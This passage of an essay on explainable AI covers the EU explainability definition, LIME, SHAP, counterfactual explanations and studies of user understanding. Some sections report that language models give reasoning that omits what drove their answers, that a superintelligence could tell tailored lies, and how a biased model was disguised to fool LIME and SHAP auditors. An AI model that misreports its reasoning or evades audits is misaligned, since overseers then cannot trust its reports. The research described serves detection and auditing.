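|---|---|---|
| Designers can say why | Scorecard with five features | Scorecard with 300 engineered features |
| Designers cannot say why | Chatbot | Neural network that estimates the exchange-correlation energy of a molecule |

The last of these networks estimates a correction term in quantum chemistry. Chemists could tell an outsider that it helps them predict how molecules behave, but that describes only its purpose. Its inputs and outputs have no everyday names.

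The chatbot is both explainable and a black box, and the large scorecard is neither. The large scorecard would count as explainable if "it adds up 300 facts about you" were a sufficient account. The chemistry network would too, if an account of its purpose were enough. The non-technical criterion would then exclude none of these systems, while the designers' ability to explain an output would vary as much as before.

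The glossary's separate entry for "black box", which the JRC (2022) took from Wikipedia, describes a system that people can view in terms of its inputs and outputs "without any knowledge of its internal workings". By that definition, even the five-feature scorecard is a black box to an applicant if the bank keeps the points secret, although its designers know them. The glossary therefore uses "black box" both for systems whose workings are unknown to outsiders and for those whose workings are unknown to everyone.

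### What the checklist repairs

A defender of the expert group can fairly object to judging it by two sentences in a glossary, since its questionnaire covers much of what they leave out. The group introduces the questions on explainability by saying that they concern the ability to explain both a system's technical processes and the reasoning behind its decisions or predictions. A bank that took this seriously would have to give more than a general description of its software.

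Others read the list the same way. In *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, the suggested evidence for the transparency requirement includes an explanation for each case, as well as records of the data and models. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that follows the list's seven requirements, has a heading for the explainability of "outputs and decisions".

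For black boxes, the group accepts traceability, auditing and open communication in place of an explanation, as long as the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The questionnaire asks whether the organisation can trace a decision back to the data and the model or rules behind it, whether it keeps adequate logs, and whether independent third parties can audit the system. It also asks whether users know about the system's limitations, such as its error rate.

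These measures can help the applicant whom the bank's neural network refused. A log would show which version of the network the bank used and what data the network received, so the bank could spot if another customer's missed payments had been attributed to the applicant by mistake. An auditor who compared thousands of decisions might find that the network refuses one group far more often than another with the same repayment record.

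However, the applicant could not learn from the log or the audit why a correct record led to a score of 71. The group confusingly calls traceability and auditing "other explainability measures", although their purpose here is to make up for an explanation that nobody can give. Good documentation makes a black box safer without making it explainable.

The group's question about surveying users comes closest to requiring understanding. In a footnote, the group adds that if the developers don't deal with users directly, the organisation has to make sure that users understand the system and report any misunderstandings to the developers. This goes well beyond "can be explained", since it makes somebody responsible for checking whether the explanation worked.

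But the group distinguishes users from subjects, the people a system affects. At the bank, the loan officer is a user and the applicant is a subject, unless she operates the system herself through an app. Although the group wants the people affected to understand decisions, both of its questions on explainability mention only users. The bank could answer "yes" by surveying its loan officers every month, even if it never surveyed an applicant.

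The checklist therefore covers single outputs, which the definition omits, and partly covers who explains and whether anybody understands. Neither question covers whether the explanation is true. The checklist also doesn't help people who have only the definition, such as readers of the Joint Research Centre's compilation, which copied the glossary entry by itself.

### Critics of the list

Published criticism has dealt mostly with the questionnaire as a tool. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, welcome the questionnaire because it moves the debate from principles to procedures. They do not discuss the wording of the entry on explainability, but several of their objections weaken the defence that the questionnaire makes up for that wording.

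Organisations use the tool to assess themselves, which Radclyffe and colleagues compare to marking one's own homework. The online version turns the answers into a diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements but doesn't show how much each question contributes, so a bank that has never surveyed anyone can't tell how much its "no" lowered its transparency score. The tool also doesn't account for risk. Radclyffe and colleagues note that software for allocating seats on an aeroplane needs much less governance than software for flying it. The expert group says that the need for explainability depends on how serious an error would be, but the seriousness of an error doesn't affect the score.

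*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which discusses AI tools for hospitals, counts 63 questions in the list and warns that yes-or-no answers are not enough to judge whether a tool is trustworthy. For example, a developer could answer "yes" to the question "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" after giving them only one sentence about predicting the next word.

There is also some evidence of problems with the definitions. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in a European project found the list reliable and easy to use, but it also cites an earlier study whose participants were unsure whether the list's definitions covered their work. This is weak evidence against any particular entry. More directly relevant are the objections a panel raised to a different definition, that of an explanation in health AI. *Explainable AI* (2024) reports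 that 69 per cent of the participants rated their agreement with a draft at 5 or 6, but that participants repeatedly asked for a less vague definition that distinguished the AI from its output. Their main criticism was that one definition could hardly suit everybody, because an explanation depends on who needs it and why.

Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, find similar problems across official documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, which they say often rely on "coarse notions" of explanation. They think this may be partly because there is no consensus on what counts as a valid explanation of an algorithm. They also warn that vague terms give whoever provides the explanation a lot of discretion and make it easier to look ethical without changing anything. In their account, the expert group's 2019 guidelines called for explanations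 suited to the expertise of the audience, which might be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The 2020 definition mentions only the layperson.

Stricter wording was available at the time. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) also calls for plain, non-technical language, but adds that the explanation should make the rationale behind the algorithm's part in a decision as easy to understand as possible, so that the person affected can critically evaluate the outcome. A bank could not meet that standard by describing its software in general terms.

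*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes further and offers a practical check, that a "significant proportion" of test persons with the same level of qualification as the intended audience confirm that the explanations are clear. It lists this check separately for explanations of how the application works and of individual outputs. "Significant" is vague, and people may say that an explanation is clear when they have misunderstood it. But the two separate checks would at least prevent the chatbot from passing on a general explanation alone. Its developers could easily find people who understand that it predicts the next word, but they would also have to explain to them what it said about the treaty.

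## Can a plain-language explanation of a black box be true?

The expert group's definition does not require an explanation to be true. This hardly matters when designers understand their system, because they can describe what they know. With a black box, someone has to construct the explanation from outside, usually by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such post-hoc explanations "must be wrong".

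She argues that if a simple model gave the same output as the bank's network for every possible applicant, the bank could replace the network with the simple model. So either the bank doesn't need the network, or the simple model differs from it for some applicants.

Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how closely the two models agree. Rudin points out that an explanation with 90 per cent fidelity is wrong one time in ten, and those errors can be concentrated in one group. Suppose the network refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the simple model would accept 100 of those 200 but agrees with the network on everyone else. Fidelity is still 90 per cent, but the explanation is wrong for half of the refusals, and refused applicants are the people most likely to ask for one.

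The argument applies only to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole network. When the designers tell the applicant that her score would have been 83 instead of 71 without the missed payments, they know this is true because they reran the network with that change. Their explanation is far simpler than the network and omits nearly everything about how it works, but that doesn't make it false.

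### The same outputs from different features

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that two models can agree about almost everybody and still use different features. Her example is a model that predicts whether somebody released from prison will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. But in the data she has worked with, both are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well by using race. People who used the second model to explain the first would then tell somebody that the first predicts they will be arrested again because they are black, which would be false however well the outputs matched.

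Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it accused COMPAS of racial bias. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that its own model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Her objection removes one piece of evidence against COMPAS but doesn't clear it, since its workings are secret. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

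The same mistake can make a biased system look fair. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. From the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants, the students marked those that a bail model should or should not use. They most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

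The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They wrote it as readable if-then rules so they could show some students exactly how it worked, and built three imitations to show the others. Each student saw one of the four versions and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
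|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An imitation using race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An imitation using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| An imitation using only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten for each version, so the percentages are rough. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and it appeared even though the researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The six remaining students could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

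An imitation can leave out race and keep its accuracy if other features carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity, meaning that the explanation predicts every output of the model. In their proof, a forbidden feature always has the same value as a permitted one. A model that uses the forbidden feature and an explanation that uses the permitted one will then give the same outputs. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that an explanation gives the right reasons.

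### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

Rudin's remedy is to use interpretable models, which she believes are often just as accurate. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people will not have this option with advanced AI. He makes two claims about "certain decisions" of such systems. The first, unexplainability, is that no explanation of these decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no person could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of them. He exempts narrow systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

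He gives the example of a mortgage lender whose neural network uses 100 features. A list of all the features and weights would be useless to the applicant. Naming only the top one or two would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. This is much like Rudin's argument, and the same reply works. The lender can rerun the network with one feature changed and report the result without claiming that the other 99 did nothing.

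Yampolskiy also argues from the theory of data compression. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N zeros and ones, but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. He treats explaining a decision as compressing the model and data behind it, and concludes that some decisions have no exact explanation shorter than the model itself. The counting is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, not that real models are among them. There is some reason to doubt that they are, since models learn from regularities in data. An explanation of one decision also doesn't need enough information to rebuild the model.

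He considers whether an AI system could make only decisions it can explain. He rejects this because the system would then sometimes pass over the best decision, which could be dangerous. Some people, though, would happily accept that drawback in return for decisions that can be explained.

Yampolskiy's other formal argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and has rules a computer could check leaves some true statements unprovable. He compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, so some decisions would have no explanation. But a model reaches its output through a finite calculation, and a complete record of that calculation proves that the input leads to the output. The bank's designers could write out this record by hand in about 34 hours. It may still be impossible to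 prove that the decision was correct.

Yampolskiy combines these two things when he describes an ideal explanation as a proof of correctness. His example is a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That would be an excellent reason for the sacrifice, but the program might have found the move in some other way. He also concedes that matching decisions with conjectures does not necessarily preserve what the decisions mean, so it is hard to see how the theorem applies to explanations of them.

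His more persuasive argument is about human limits. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. Adults give young children simplified or false answers about where babies come from, and he expects a superintelligence to be in a similar position when it talks to adults. It could also tailor believable lies to the listener. This may well be right, but nobody can test it yet, and "certain decisions" could mean only one in a million. His conclusion that a "non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable" is a much stronger claim, and the five-feature scorecard is a counterexample unless we call anything a person can follow trivial.

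### How LIME approximates one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a popular method for explaining a model's individual outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed it, accept in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They aim only for an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near the case in question. LIME only needs to run the model, not examine its internal workings.

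To explain the applicant's score, somebody first describes her application in terms a person can understand, such as "two missed payments" and "six years in the same job". The software makes thousands of variants of the application by randomly removing or changing some of these items, and runs the bank's network on each one. It then weights each variant by its similarity to the real application. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the real application, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

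Next, the software fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the network and π stands for the similarity weights. L is the sum over all variants of the squared difference between the outputs of *f* and *g*, multiplied by each variant's weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits *g* to a fixed number of features. The remaining features and their weights in *g* are the explanation. For a model made of 1,000 decision trees, Ribeiro and colleagues could produce an explanation from 5,000 variants in under three seconds on a laptop.

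LIME revealed something true and useful about a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The model was right about 94 per cent of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that for one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Anybody could check this by counting, and it was a good reason not to use the model on other text.

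LIME's developers point out some of its limits. If the model's output changes irregularly even among similar cases, no weighted sum may be faithful to it. The description may also leave out what matters. For images, LIME switches patches on and off, so it can't explain a model that classifies every sepia photograph as retro, because the sepia is in all the patches. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the variants and showing users the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process has its own sources of uncertainty. For example, a second run with different random variants can give somewhat different weights.

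### Shapley values and two models that look the same

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a related method called SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In SHAP the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for some baseline. The method adds the applicant's features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages the results over every possible order. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

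φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The sum covers every possible S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The last bracket is the change in the model's output when *i* is added to S.

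Suppose two models score applicants using only income and credit history, each of which is either good or bad. Model A gives 1 if both are good and 0 otherwise. Model B gives half a point for each one that is good. Both models give 0 to the baseline applicant, whose income and credit history are both bad, and 1 to an applicant with both good.

| Order of adding features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
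| Income, then credit history | income adds 0, credit history adds 1 | each adds 0.5 |
| Credit history, then income | credit history adds 0, income adds 1 | each adds 0.5 |
| Shapley values (average) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

With two features, the fraction in the formula is always ½, so the value of income is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 under model A and ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 under model B. Under either model, a bank could tell the successful applicant that her income and her credit history each contributed half of her score.

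Suppose her credit history turns bad. Her score falls to 0 under model A but only to 0.5 under model B. If the bank lends to anyone with at least 0.5, she loses her loan offer under A and keeps it under B. Most people would probably take the bank's sentence as a description of B. The sentence is true of A only as a statement about an average over orders, which the applicant has never heard of.

LIME can distinguish these models, but only with suitable settings. If it counts all four combinations of good and bad equally, its best weighted sum also gives each feature a weight of 0.5 under both models. If it almost ignores the combination where both features are bad, which is least like the applicant, the weights approach 1 each for model A and stay at 0.5 for model B. Someone has to choose the setting, and the applicant wouldn't know there was a choice.

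Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must contribute zero, and a feature's contribution must not shrink if the model changes to depend on that feature as much as before or more. These conditions are sensible for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee that a person can predict how the output will change when a feature changes.

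The trouble comes from interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Shapley values split each joint effect equally among the features involved (*InstaSHAP*, 2025). *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where the features are independent and average zero. When all three equal 1, they get equal credit, although changing X₂ or X₃ affects the output twice as much as changing X₁. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024), say that SHAP explanations can be misleading for this reason. Listing a contribution for every combination of features would fix the problem, but 20 features have 1,048,575 combinations. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken propose grouping only features that interact significantly.

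*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the problem for SHAP and similar methods. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, people who see only these values cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Even a value of zero doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant. Suppose a fraud check flags a purchase if either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both. When a fully foreign purchase is compared with a fully domestic one, both features get a Shapley value of zero, because switching a feature from domestic to foreign adds 1 if it is switched first and subtracts 1 if it is switched second. Yet making either feature of the foreign purchase domestic would trigger the flag.

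Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew such a conclusion, inferring from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem is about the worst case and doesn't apply to linear models, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model many times with changed inputs to answer it. This method is much less elegant than the Shapley formula, but it would have worked immediately for the applicant with the good credit history.

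### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

A neural network can't normally run if an input such as income is missing, so SHAP fills in missing features with values from other cases, often as if the features were independent. Like LIME, it therefore runs the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could exploit this.

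The researchers used COMPAS scores for 6,172 defendants, crime rates for 1,994 American communities, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset they built a model that based its decisions only on race or, for the loans, only on gender. They then trained a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP would create. A disguised version of each model used race or gender when the detector classified a record as real, and a harmless decoy feature otherwise.

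The disguise worked well against LIME. With one decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first for all the test records in both crime datasets and 91 per cent of those in the loan dataset. For one defendant, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy got a weight of 0.42. The disguise worked somewhat less well against SHAP. It removed race or gender from first place for all the communities in the test data, 84 per cent of the defendants and 85 per cent of the loans. With two decoys, it succeeded for only 67 per cent of the defendants and 71 per cent of the communities.

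To fool SHAP, a developer would have had to give up some of the discrimination he wanted to hide. The version built to fool it matched the openly biased model's decisions on 75 to 91 per cent of test records, depending on the dataset, whereas the version built to fool LIME always matched them.

Most companies presumably don't build such models, but the experiment matters for an auditor who has to rule one out using only LIME or SHAP explanations. An auditor who could see the decisions themselves would easily catch these particular models without any explanation. They were biased on real records, so sorting their real decisions by race or gender would show the pattern.

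### "You would have been accepted if"

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explaining a decision without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000 and that it would have offered him one if his income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation states what the output would have been if certain features had had different values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it describes the smallest change that produces the desired result.

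The bank can check that such a statement is true by running the model with the new values, and almost anyone can understand it. Wachter and colleagues want it to help people understand a decision, find grounds to challenge it and learn what to change, and they argue that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. Counterfactuals also distinguish model A from model B. With a pass mark of 0.5, an applicant with a poor income and a poor credit history has to improve both under A, but improving either is enough under B.

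A true counterfactual can still be bad advice. The bank could correctly tell the applicant who failed the five-feature scorecard with 50 points that she would have scored 60 if she had spent less than a fifth of her income on debt. Suppose she then takes a better-paid job, which brings her debt payments below a fifth of her income. She gains 10 points for that but loses 15 for having just started the job, leaving her with 45. The counterfactual assumed that everything else stayed the same, but the new job that raised her income also reduced her time in her current job.

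*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes several such assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that the model will stay the same, but the bank may have retrained it by the time the applicant comes back. A third is that if raising a feature's value helps, raising it further won't hurt. If a network approves an applicant with an income of £45,000, most people will assume that it would also approve the same applicant with £50,000, but the counterfactual doesn't guarantee this.

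The same work warns that these explanations give decision-makers unchecked power, because they choose which facts to mention. A bank could tell an applicant about her income but not mention a postcode that would also have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals. This helps, but somebody still has to select them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons, with several types of each, and finds that nearly all existing software produces only one type. An applicant who gets one counterfactual therefore sees only a small part of what is true about her case, and the bank may have chosen the part that suits it.

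### When a language model explains itself

A chatbot can explain its own answers in fluent plain language, without a second model fitted for the purpose. But it produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the earlier answer.

Training may favor explanations that people like over ones that are true. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary faulty self-driving car that stops whenever it rains, with a separate model to explain its actions. Passengers are happier to hear that the car stopped for a red light, so the explaining model may learn to give that reason instead. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and people can rate an explanation highly when they have no way to check it.

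*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. The study used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. It gave them multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. Their written reasoning defended the wrong answer on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples.

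Anthropic repeated this kind of test on newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The design is convincing because the researchers added the hint themselves and so knew what had changed the answer.

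The circuit-tracing study by Lindsey and colleagues gives an even clearer example, because it compares a model's explanation of its calculation with the calculation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. The researchers found that one part of the model estimated the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

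This is a good explanation of why 36 plus 59 is 95, but a false account of what the model did. Rudin likewise distinguishes explanations of how a model works from explanations of how the world works. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions of it, and learned to do addition in some other way. A student who asked the chatbot about its method would get a clear, non-technical and sincere-sounding answer, and would have no reason to doubt it.

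People also make up reasons for what they have done. Yampolskiy mentions experiments in which patients with a surgically divided brain did this. The similarity makes the behaviour of language models less strange, but their explanations are no more reliable because of it.

What a model writes about its reasoning can be part of the calculation, so it would also be wrong to dismiss all of it. When a model works through a long problem in writing, each step becomes part of the input for the next. But a reader can't tell from the text alone which steps mattered or what the model left out. Anthropic's Jacobian lens can detect some of the concepts that a model doesn't write down.

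Researchers have begun to study whether models can report on their internal states more accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a concept into a model while it was running and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In those trials, it reported something about its own state that it hadn't read in the conversation.

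Training can help models explain themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing research methods to find out, for example, which words in a prompt had influenced an answer, then trained models to give these findings in words. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions about themselves, and they generally explained their own workings better than other models did, even more capable ones. This suggests that models have some access to their own processing that outsiders lack. But the researchers could train and mark the models only on facts that other methods had already established, and those methods miss a great deal.

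### Can an explanation be false in places and still help?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. He compares them to idealised models in science, which deliberately misrepresent their subject but still give people genuine understanding of it. For example, physicists often treat the molecules of a gas as points that exert no forces on each other. No real gas is like that, but the model correctly shows how the pressure of the air in a tyre rises with temperature. It would be a mistake to reject the model because it doesn't describe the air completely.

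Rudin argues that a simple explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If Fleisher is right, this is a fault only when the difference affects the question somebody is asking. LIME's finding about the word "Posting" passes this test, since the word's exact weight didn't matter to anyone deciding whether to use the model. The bail explanation that left out race fails, despite its 98.2 per cent agreement, because the law students cared about race more than almost anything else.

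The comparison with science is imperfect because an applicant who reads a letter from her bank doesn't know where its simplifications break down, and often the bank doesn't either. Physicists know roughly when the simple gas model breaks down, such as when a gas is close to turning into a liquid, and have long tested it against real gases. A warning label may not solve the applicant's problem. The students in the bail study had one, and most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

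Fleisher's defence therefore holds when the people giving an explanation know which questions it can answer and have checked it against the model for those questions. Saying that income and credit history each contributed half the score is a harmless simplification if the applicant only wants to know whether both counted. If she wants to know how missing a payment would affect her score, the bank should run the model with her credit history changed to bad and see whether the score is 0.5 or 0 before it answers.

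## Do non-specialists understand the explanations they are given?

People can hear an accurate explanation of a system, such as one a bank uses to assess applicants, and still believe something false about it. Researchers check for this with comprehension tests, in which people use an explanation to answer questions about the system.

With the five-feature scorecard, for example, a tester could describe a new applicant and ask what the system will decide. The applicant might have one late payment, debts that take 45 per cent of income, accounts averaging 12 years old, four accounts in good standing and three years in the same job. That applicant gets 55 points, so the right answer is that the system will refuse the loan. The tester could also ask what would change the result. Cutting the debt payments to a third of income would add 15 points, which is enough for the loan.

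A harder test of understanding is whether people can spot the system's mistakes. The scorecard gives 30 points to anyone without late payments, including a person who has never borrowed and so has had no payments to miss. Someone who had only learned to add up the points, without thinking about how the scorecard works, might not notice this.

Many studies avoid these questions and ask people how well they think they understand, although people are bad at judging their own understanding. A self-rating is easy to collect and doesn't require the researcher to work out right answers. It would also be the simplest way for a bank to follow the expert group's suggestion of surveying users.

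### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how things work in more detail than they do. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

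Part of the reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can mean either. Somebody who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker doesn't want to hear about short-range radio waves. A loan officer who knows where to enter an applicant's income and read the score could honestly say she understands the software.

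Receiving an explanation does not necessarily remove the illusion of understanding. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, as in an online video. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

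Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system. Their participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders on an imaginary lending website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a default risk predicted by a model made of 100 decision trees. Red and blue shading, based on Shapley values, showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

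The researchers asked 107 online participants to rate their understanding five times, again from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant participants thought they understood the features' relative importance.

| Stage | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After studying the explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 4.61 |
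| After predicting the model's output for new requests | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions they got right | 3.64 |

They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly. Six of the questions offered five possible answers and two offered three, so guessing would get about 1.9 right on average. Another 40 people, who worked through the study with a moderator on a video call, averaged 2.85. Both groups did only slightly better than chance.

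The experiment had no group that took the test without explanations, so we can't know how many of the correct answers were due to the explanations. It does show that self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding, because the online participants got two-thirds of the questions wrong and still rated their understanding at 4.63 until they were told their results.

### How often do researchers test their claims?

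In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the papers that test explanations on people. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, included some test of their method with people.

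The true figure is almost certainly higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of research. The search would have missed Chromik and colleagues' experiment with 147 participants, for example, because the paper's title and abstract contain none of the listed phrases about testing. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine-tenths of the studies, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their claims. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that only one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated a method with users. That may be a better estimate for papers that propose new methods.

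Some of the 109 relevant papers without a test claimed that their method was explainable by design and so didn't need one. Others treated it as obvious that people would understand a short explanation or one in ordinary language. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, and argue that nobody can call it successful until someone confirms that they received and understood it.

A paper could also count as having tested its method even if the test revealed little. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part. Many asked only whether participants found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. Such questions will probably get the answer the researcher wants.

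### Predicting a price and noticing a mistake

The experiments that measure understanding show that it has several parts, and that an explanation may improve one and harm another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. All participants in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, and the researchers varied only what they revealed about the model.

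Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one with eight. Within each group, some could see how the model calculated its prediction, for instance that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others could not. Of these four versions, the researchers expected the two-feature model with the visible calculation to be the easiest to understand.

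In one sense it was, because people who saw it were better than everyone else at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, although they would have done better by accepting them. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not affect their estimates.

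The researchers then tested whether people could spot a bad prediction. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued far too highly because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the model's price per bathroom had the information they needed to recognise this mistake, but they stayed closer to the model's valuation than people who couldn't see that figure.

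Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. They also thought that people who could predict the model's high price might have fixed on it before making their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they knew anything about the model, and the difference between visible and hidden models disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible model did significant harm only among people who had not seen the warning.

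In these experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model were worse than others at noticing that it had gone wrong. This is a good reason not to use a test of one kind of understanding as a substitute for a test of another. Loan officers who can perfectly predict the decisions of a bank's scorecard might still fail to notice when it goes wrong. However, the experiments used one kind of model and one fairly low-stakes task, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

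### Exact rules in plain English

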